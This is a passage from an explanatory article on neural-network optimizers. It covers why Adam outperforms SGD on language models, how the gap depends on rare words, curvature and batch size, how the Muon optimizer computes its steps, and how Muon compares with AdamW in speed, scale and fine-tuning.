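On language models, SGD does much worse than Adam at ordinary batch sizes. In Orvieto and Gower's experiments comparing Adam with Signum, SGD ended at a perplexity of 53.62, against 21.86 for Adam. Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient whose total length exceeds a limit, improved SGD to 37.76. The rest of this section covers the difference in final training loss when both optimizers are well tuned, called the Adam–SGD gap, and its proposed causes.

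### Similarity to sign descent

Without averaging or ε, Adam is exactly sign descent, which moves every weight by α against the sign of its gradient. Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, closed 96% of the perplexity gap between SGD and Adam in these experiments. It closed about 91% of the gap when SGD used clipping, which is the fairer baseline. Most of Adam's advantage therefore comes from ignoring the relative sizes of different weights' gradients.

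The remaining few percent are expensive: Signum needs about a third more data and compute than Adam for the same result.

Orvieto and Gower also looked for a way to simplify Adam without hurting its performance. In 200 runs over a grid of step sizes and decay rates, the best β2 rose with β1, and setting the two equal came close to the best result for every β1 they tried. At other batch sizes, perplexity with equal decay rates was at most 0.3 points higher than with the best β2, whereas Signum's was 1.37 points higher than Adam's. The finding held for models with 410 million weights and for twice the training data. They recommend β1 = β2 as the default for language models of about this size, which leaves one decay rate to tune.

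Sign descent narrows down which part of Adam helps. It does not explain why language models in particular need it.

### Rare words

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) point to word frequencies as a reason for Adam's advantage over SGD. In ordinary text, the k-th most common word appears with frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so rare words together make up a large share of the data. They trained a small GPT-2, an early language model, on Wikipedia text and split the words into ten groups by frequency, each covering a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam improved on all ten.

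A toy loss shows why gradient descent learns rare words slowly. Give each word k a single weight w_k and a loss of w_k²/2, and average these losses using the word frequencies π_k. Gradient descent with step size α then multiplies w_k by (1 − απ_k) at each step. Suppose one word makes up a tenth of the text and another a ten-thousandth. With α = 10, the first weight reaches its target of zero in one step, while the second shrinks by 0.1% per step and is still at 37% of its starting value after 1,000 steps. Raising α much further makes the first weight overshoot and diverge. Sign descent moves both weights at the same speed, because π_k does not affect the sign of the gradient.

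To show that uneven class frequencies cause the gap, Kunstner and colleagues reproduced it on image data, where it is normally absent. They took the MNIST digits, with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by stamping barcodes onto copies. Gradient descent stalled on the rare half of the data, but Adam did not. A residual network on ImageNet behaved similarly when the class frequencies followed the 1/k rule. Several of these experiments computed each gradient on the full dataset, which rules out noise between batches as the cause. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD. The researchers do not claim that rare words are the only cause.

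### Curvature that differs between parts of a transformer

Modern language models are transformers, networks that alternate simple layers with attention layers, in which each word draws information from other words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, argue that this mixture of parts hurts SGD. They studied curvature, which is how fast the slopes change as the weights move. An optimizer needs to take shorter steps where curvature is high than where it is low.

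The overall distribution of curvatures looked much the same in transformers and convolutional networks, but in transformers it varied far more from one block of weights to another. A block might be the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word) or one matrix inside an attention layer. The average distance between two blocks' distributions was about 0.1 in the convolutional networks, 53 in the language model BERT, 83 in GPT-2 and 286 in a vision transformer (ViT), which applies attention to patches of an image. SGD fell further behind Adam as this distance rose. It also trailed Adam on MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, where the distance was 35.

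For bowl-shaped quadratic losses, *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) proves that gradient descent needs a number of steps at least proportional to the condition number of the whole problem, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Adam's number of steps depends on the largest condition number within any single block. If curvatures run from 1 to 10 in one block and from 1,000 to 10,000 in another, the condition number is 10,000 for the whole problem and 10 within each block. The speedup the paper quotes is far smaller than that difference, about fivefold. The argument assumes that the blocks barely interact, which the paper did not verify for convolutional networks.

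The two explanations conflict on vision transformers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that SGD did much worse than Adam on ImageNet, while Kunstner and colleagues found that the two optimizers did about equally well there as long as the classes were balanced. Tuning may explain some of the difference, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues used default momentum settings and later work favors much higher momentum for SGD.

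### Large batches

In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) looked for conditions under which SGD works on language models. They trained models with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 text sequences. Adam did about equally well at every batch size, while SGD matched it at 64 and fell behind as batches grew. With even smaller batches and long training, SGD beat Adam on a model with 410 million weights (batch size 8) and on one with a billion (batch size 16).

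With a fixed amount of text, however, a batch size of 1,024 allows only a sixteenth as many steps as a batch size of 64, so the researchers also compared runs with equal numbers of steps. SGD kept improving with more steps and could eventually catch up, which suggests that large batches slow it down but don't make it fail.

Adam's update rule may explain why it benefits more than SGD from larger batches. When noise dominates a gradient, Adam's average step is proportional to the true slope divided by the noise. A batch four times as large has half the noise, so Adam moves about twice as far per step. SGD's average step is the learning rate α times the true slope, regardless of the noise. Training on the same number of examples then takes a quarter as many steps, so SGD covers a quarter of the distance and Adam about half. Adam stops gaining from larger batches in this way once noise no longer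 dominates.

These results also count against an older theory that Adam outperforms SGD because it handles noisy gradients better. SGD does best with small batches, where gradients are noisiest.

### Testing the causes against each other

In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) tested these causes on text, images, DNA and molecules, using transformers and other networks for each type of data. No single cause accounted for all the results.

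The gap between Adam and SGD can occur without attention. On a GPT-style model with 50 million weights, trained on a billion tokens at a batch size of 1,024, SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's. When researchers replaced attention with convolutions, SGD's loss was about 10% higher than Adam's.

Adam can also outperform SGD on data without rare words. A transformer trained on the human genome, one letter at a time, has a vocabulary of five tokens: the four DNA letters, which are about equally common, and a marker for unread positions. At a batch size of 256, SGD's final loss was about 11% higher than Adam's. When the task was to predict a chemical property of molecules, which involves no classes, the difference was about 20%.

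Rare classes also do not guarantee a gap between Adam and SGD. ImageNet-21K, a version of ImageNet with about 19,000 classes in this study, has class frequencies as skewed as those of words. A vision transformer trained on it at a batch size of 256 had a final loss about 12% lower with SGD than with Adam. The researchers also reproduced the gap that Kunstner and colleagues had found on a skewed ImageNet subset, then shrank it by 93% by using a more modern network and gradient clipping.

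The vision transformer also fits the curvature explanation poorly, because that type of network had the highest score for differences between blocks. But Zhang, Islamov and colleagues had modernized their vision transformer and reported no curvature measurements for it, so its blocks may have been more alike.

Both explanations still seem at least partly right for language models. Using Adam only for the output layer and SGD for the rest closed 69% of the gap between SGD and Adam. Using Adam only for the embeddings closed 33%. These two layers hold separate weights for each word, so rare words should cause the most trouble there. Using Adam for both of these layers and the normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, with SGD for the rest, left the result only 1% behind full Adam.

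Small design choices can even reverse the ranking of Adam and SGD. The next table starts from ResNet-50, a standard residual network, and adds features of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, one at a time. Each run made one pass through ImageNet-21K with a batch size of 1,024.

| Network | Adam's loss | SGD's loss | SGD relative to Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | −13.0% |
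| + layer normalization | 7.725 | 7.162 | −7.3% |
| + GELU, a smoother activation function | 6.275 | 6.306 | +0.5% |
| + separate filters for each channel | 6.071 | 6.791 | +11.9% |
| Full ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 | +15.5% |

None of these changes adds attention or alters the data. The oldest network trained with SGD has the lowest loss in the table, though a single pass over the data is very short for image training.

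### The crossover batch size

In most of these settings, SGD did better at small batch sizes and Adam did better at large ones. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues call the batch size at which Adam overtakes SGD the crossover batch size. It depends on both the data and the network, and it was largest for images, which is consistent with SGD's long success on image tasks. Two cases had no crossover in the range tested, because Adam did better on DNA even at a batch size of 1 and SGD did better with ResNet-50 even at 65,536.

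The researchers also offer a theoretical model, which replaces Adam with Signum and clipped SGD with a version that always normalizes the gradient's length. For a simple quadratic loss, the comparison depends on the sum of all curvatures divided by the largest one. If the loss curves much more sharply in a few directions than in the rest, this ratio is small, and larger batches favor Signum. If it curves about equally in all directions, the ratio is large, and SGD stays ahead at every batch size. The model allows for all three observed patterns, but it compares upper bounds on the size of the gradient, and the two bounds measure that size differently, so the model is at best suggestive about which optimizer reaches the lower loss.

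The researchers tuned both optimizers unusually thoroughly, trying several step sizes for each batch size, usually spaced by factors of ten, with four momentum values from 0.9 to 0.999. Following Orvieto and Gower, they set Adam's two decay rates equal, so each optimizer had two numbers to tune. The main GPT comparison took 200 runs. Both optimizers used clipping and a step size that rose during the first 10% of training and then fell to zero. The main runs had no weight decay, but spot checks with weight decay showed the same trend, as did results on held-out text and images.

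Keeping β1 and β2 equal affects the comparison at small batch sizes. When the researchers tuned them separately on the GPT model, Adam roughly matched SGD at batch sizes of 16 and 1, with a β2 of 0.999 and 0.9999 respectively. With β2 this close to 1, v barely changes from step to step, and Adam behaves much like SGD with a fixed step size for each weight. Srećković and colleagues had held β2 at 0.95, so SGD's wins over Adam on small batches of text may partly reflect Adam's settings.

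The gap between the optimizers also depends on training length. When the vision transformer was trained for 4 or 16 passes through the images, the gap shrank toward zero, whichever optimizer had been ahead. A GPT model trained for 80 passes through 10 million tokens reached a training loss near zero with either optimizer. In a single pass through a billion tokens, SGD stayed behind, even when it took over partway through a run started with Adam. Most of the models were small, and the largest language model in the study had 250 million weights, so the crossover points for today's largest models are unknown. Adam was also less sensitive to its settings throughout, an advantage that comparing only each optimizer's best run does not show.

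## How much compute Adam saves, and the optimizers that now compete with it

Kingma and Ba's paper had nearly 250,000 citations by July 2026, which makes it one of the most cited scientific papers of all time, according to Heilman and Mohanty. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2015, and the conference gave it a Test of Time award ten years later. The organizers credited Adam with making training faster and more stable across many kinds of network.

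The language models of that decade used Adam with few changes beyond its settings. BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all kept β1 at 0.9. BERT kept β2 at 0.999, but the other three lowered it to 0.95, so that v reflects only about the last 20 gradients. Weight decay rose from 0.01 in BERT to 0.1 in Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3 and Llama 2 also clipped their gradients and lowered α along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak.

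### Adam's compute-equivalent gain

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss. If SGD takes ten days to reach a given loss and Adam takes six on the same machine, Adam's gain is 10/6, or about 1.67, and it saves 40% of the compute. The gain can differ between small and large models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that AdamW was 1.67 times as compute-efficient as SGD. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights at a batch size of 64, and gave SGD the high momentum (0.98) that Srećković and colleagues recommend. Adam and AdamW differed negligibly. Of the changes they tested on this transformer, only moving the normalization layers ahead of the attention layers helped more, with a gain of 1.87 times. The target loss was 5.3, a perplexity of about 200,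 so these results describe early training of a very small model.

To see whether the gain grows with scale, the researchers trained transformers of up to 29 million weights with each optimizer and fitted a power law to the loss. Adam and SGD improved with compute at about the same rate, so Adam's advantage stayed roughly constant within this range. By contrast, the gain from switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers rose from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one, and the fitted curves put it at about 77 for the compute budgets of 2017.

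Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the budgets of 2023 and added estimates from other work. They arrived at a total gain of 3,360 for 2012–2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 |

A factor of 3,360 is between eleven and twelve doublings, and Adam's factor of 1.67 is about three quarters of a doubling. Because gains overlap, Adam's contribution to the total may be smaller than 1.67 suggests. Multiplying the separately measured gains over an LSTM gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together achieved only 7.9.

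The total is very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had estimated 22,000 from published results for hundreds of models. Gundlach and colleagues found that their total ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the LSTM and transformer scaling exponents changes by 25% in either direction, and that range includes the earlier estimate. The division of credit between architecture and optimizer is also partly arbitrary. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network with AdamW, so the 352 counts as a gain from architecture. If large transformers would have been impractical without Adam, part of that gain depends on Adam too.

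### Why the gain may be larger in practice

Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up transformers trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128 sequences of 128 tokens each, or about 16,000 tokens. Large training runs need far bigger batches because they divide each batch among thousands of chips. Some of the runs in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) ended with batches of 50 or 75 million tokens.

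Since SGD usually falls behind Adam as batches grow, Adam's gain at such sizes is probably well above 1.67. This is an inference from small models, because Gundlach and colleagues did not measure the gain at large batch sizes. A developer could keep SGD's batches small, but training on a trillion tokens would then take about 61 million sequential steps, compared with 20,000 steps with batches of 50 million tokens. Compute-equivalent gain leaves out this difference in time because it counts only arithmetic operations.

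The measure also leaves out the savings from avoiding failed runs and extra tuning. SGD was notably less stable in these experiments, and a developer who has to restart a long run loses far more than a comparison of two successful runs would suggest. However, Gundlach and colleagues tuned only a few settings and acknowledge that better ones might narrow the gap.

### How Muon computes a step

Adam treats a network's weights as a long list and gives each one its own divisor. In a transformer, however, most weights belong to matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced an optimizer that uses this structure. The steps below follow the version in Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, for a weight matrix W:

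```
1.  G ← gradient of the loss for W
2.  M ← 0.95 · M + G
3.  X ← M / (square root of the sum of M's squared entries)
4.  five times:  X ← a·X + b·(X Xᵀ)·X + c·(X Xᵀ)²·X
5.  W ← W − α · (0.2 · √(larger side of W) · X + λ · W)
```

Here a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Line 2 is ordinary momentum. (In practice, Muon adds the latest gradient to 0.95 · M once more before line 3.)

Lines 3 and 4 make the update roughly equally strong in every direction. Any matrix acts along a set of perpendicular directions, with a strength in each that mathematicians call a singular value. Take this momentum matrix:

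```
2  1
1  2
```

It multiplies the direction (1, 1) by 3 and the direction (1, −1) by 1. Sign descent, which Adam resembles, would replace all four entries with 1. The resulting matrix multiplies (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 0, so the update ignores the weaker direction completely. Muon aims for the matrix that keeps the directions and sets both strengths to 1:

```
1  0
0  1
```

Computing the singular values exactly would be slow, so line 4 uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. Multiplying X by XXᵀ cubes every strength without changing the directions, so each round replaces every strength x with ax + bx³ + cx⁵. In the example, line 3 shrinks the strengths 3 and 1 to 0.95 and 0.32, and five rounds turn these into 0.75 and 1.13. The result is approximate, but Liu and colleagues found that ten rounds made the matrix more accurate without improving training.

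The rescaling in line 5 corrects for the matrix's shape. After line 4, the typical entry of a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Without rescaling, larger matrices would get smaller changes to each weight. Line 5 multiplies each entry by 0.2 × 64, which brings the typical entry to 0.2. Liu and colleagues chose 0.2 because AdamW's steps are usually between 0.2α and 0.4α, so Muon can reuse an α and a weight decay tuned for AdamW. PyTorch offers both this rescaling rule and the original one by Jordan and colleagues.

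Liu and colleagues also added the weight decay term λ · W. When they trained a model with 800 million weights on 100 billion tokens, Muon without weight decay started faster, but some weights grew too large. Muon with weight decay ended ahead of both that version and AdamW.

When a model is trained with Muon, AdamW normally still updates the embeddings, the output layer, the normalization layers and the biases. In small models these can hold most of the weights, because the embeddings make up so much of the network. Muon stores one extra number per weight instead of Adam's two, but it needs the whole momentum matrix at once to compute an update. Large training systems usually split the optimizer's stored numbers among chips. This suits Adam, which computes each weight's update separately, but with Muon the chips must first exchange their pieces of the matrix.

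### How much faster Muon is

Jordan and colleagues claimed that Muon improves sample efficiency by more than 30%, meaning that it learns more from the same data. Liu and colleagues reported that Muon matches AdamW with about 52% of the compute, which makes it roughly 1.9 times as compute-efficient.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found much smaller speedups in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. For models of up to about 500 million weights, they tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time until no change improved the loss. They measured each optimizer's speedup by estimating how much data AdamW would have needed to match its final loss. No optimizer reached 1.5 times AdamW's speed, and Muon's speedup fell from about 1.3–1.4 times on the smallest models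 to 1.1 times on the largest. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon was no longer significantly faster than NAdamW, a minor variant of AdamW, and its average score on ten downstream tests was 66.98, against AdamW's 67.15.

Wen and colleagues attribute many of the larger claimed speedups to weak baselines. Tuning only the step size in GPT-3's AdamW recipe doubled training speed for a model with 100 million weights. That is a larger gain than the 1.67-fold speedup Gundlach and colleagues measured when they replaced SGD with AdamW, so a new optimizer can easily look impressive when compared with a badly tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues also criticize Liu and colleagues for using the same settings for Muon and AdamW and for judging results from unfinished runs. The first criticism seems less damaging, since Liu and colleagues designed Muon's rescaling to work with settings tuned for AdamW, and sharing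 those settings should not favor Muon.

Wen and colleagues predicted from their results that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion weights. Later evidence makes this prediction look doubtful. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* tested two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. One had 30 billion weights and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the other had 72 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both at the standard batch size. Muon's results continued to improve with larger batches, while AdamW's did not.

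Batch size may explain some of the disagreement among benchmarks. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. They cite another study that used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens and found that two variants of Adam outperformed Muon. Muon therefore seems to improve relative to Adam as batches grow.

Muon is also not always the best of the newer methods. Soap, which applies Adam's rule in rotated coordinates, overtook it when Wen and colleagues trained small models on at least eight times the usual amount of data. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon*, Li, Fan and Li (2026) made Muon take shorter steps where gradients are inconsistent, as Adam does. Their version divides the momentum by an estimate of its noise before line 3. On a model with 1.2 billion weights, it reached Muon's final loss 1.33 times as fast, counted in steps.

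### Data saved and time saved

Most of these comparisons are based on data or arithmetic. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues also measured time, on a single A100 chip. They trained two small language models, plus a vision transformer on both balanced and skewed image classes. For each of the four tasks, they picked the best of 23 configurations per optimizer and ran five Muon and AdamW pairs from matched starting weights. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs. The table shows how the results changed when both optimizers got the same training time. Negative numbers mean that AdamW did better.

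| Task | Reduction in test loss with Muon, equal data | Reduction in average validation loss with Muon, equal time | Muon's processing speed relative to AdamW's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million weights | 4.8% | −7.0% | 38% |
| Language, 33.6 million weights | 7.0% | −3.4% | 47% |
| Images, balanced classes | 11.5% | 19.7% | 34% |
| Images, skewed classes | 26.0% | 22.3% | 41% |

Muon processed data at less than half AdamW's speed, and optimizer computations took up 56–70% of its training time, compared with 6–9% for AdamW. Muon's larger gain per example more than made up for the slower speed on images, but not on text.

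Muon's extra computation should be a smaller share of the total in large runs. Five Newton–Schulz rounds on a square matrix with d rows take about 30d³ operations, whatever the batch size. Computing that matrix's gradient on a batch of T tokens takes about 6Td², so Muon adds a fraction of roughly 5d/T. This is 47% for the larger language model here, which has 384 rows and 4,096 tokens per batch, but would be half a percent with 4,096 rows and 4 million tokens. The measured slowdown exceeded this estimate, possibly because small matrices leave much of the chip idle. Akhtar and colleagues used unoptimized reference code and warn against applying their timings to larger models.

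Muon was also harder to tune. With a single configuration picked at random, its validation loss averaged 13.7% above that of the best configuration, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. After ten picks, both were within 1% of the best.

### Large models trained with Muon

Moonshot AI, where most of Liu and colleagues work, trained its model Moonlight with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight has 16 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Moonshot then used MuonClip, a variant designed for stability, to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) also lists Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7 among the models trained with Muon.

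In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also mention GLM-5 and cite a 2026 report from DeepSeek, whose V3 model had used AdamW. Li, Fan and Li say the DeepSeek report associates Muon with faster and more stable training.

These models show that Muon works at the largest published scales, but not how much it beat AdamW by. They all come from Chinese companies that release their models' weights, so they are weak evidence about how American labs train their closed models. Li, Fan and Li still describe Adam and its variants as standard choices for training language models.

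### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset for a particular task. Most openly available models were first trained with Adam, and Liu and colleagues noticed that switching to Muon for fine-tuning gave worse results than staying with Adam. Qu and colleagues confirmed this on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The model solved 61.7% of a set of school math problems after fine-tuning with Adam, compared with 57.4% with Muon. The gap was smaller on programming problems, and there was practically no difference on commonsense questions.

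Qu and colleagues trained two models of 561 million weights from scratch, one with Adam and one with Muon, then fine-tuned each model with both optimizers. Each model did better when fine-tuned with the optimizer that had trained it. They explain this by the kinds of solutions the optimizers tend toward. Adam favors weight matrices whose largest single weight is small, while Muon favors those whose largest singular value is small. They argue that changing optimizers therefore pushes the weights away from the structure that holds what the model has learned.

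If so, restricting changes to the weights should help. Qu and colleagues tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. Llama 2 then scored 59.6% on the math problems with either optimizer, which removes the mismatch but is still below the 61.7% from full fine-tuning with Adam.

Pretraining with Muon may not give better results after fine-tuning either. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 600 million weights in nearly 600 runs, followed by 29,000 fine-tuning runs. They measured how well each model learned a new task and how much of its original ability it lost. Muon always reached a lower loss in pretraining, but once the models had seen enough data, those pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning. On a dataset of math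 questions, AdamW became the better choice at 320 pretraining tokens per weight for the smallest model and at 10 for the largest.

Moonlight was trained on about 350 tokens per weight, so AdamW would have been the better start for fine-tuning if the trend continued to models of its size, which is a long extrapolation from 600 million weights. Ruan and colleagues, however, found that language models of 124 million and 354 million weights adapted better to new tasks when they had begun with Muon. The results may conflict partly because Li, Gai and colleagues penalized a model for forgetting, while Ruan and colleagues judged transfer by performance on the new task.
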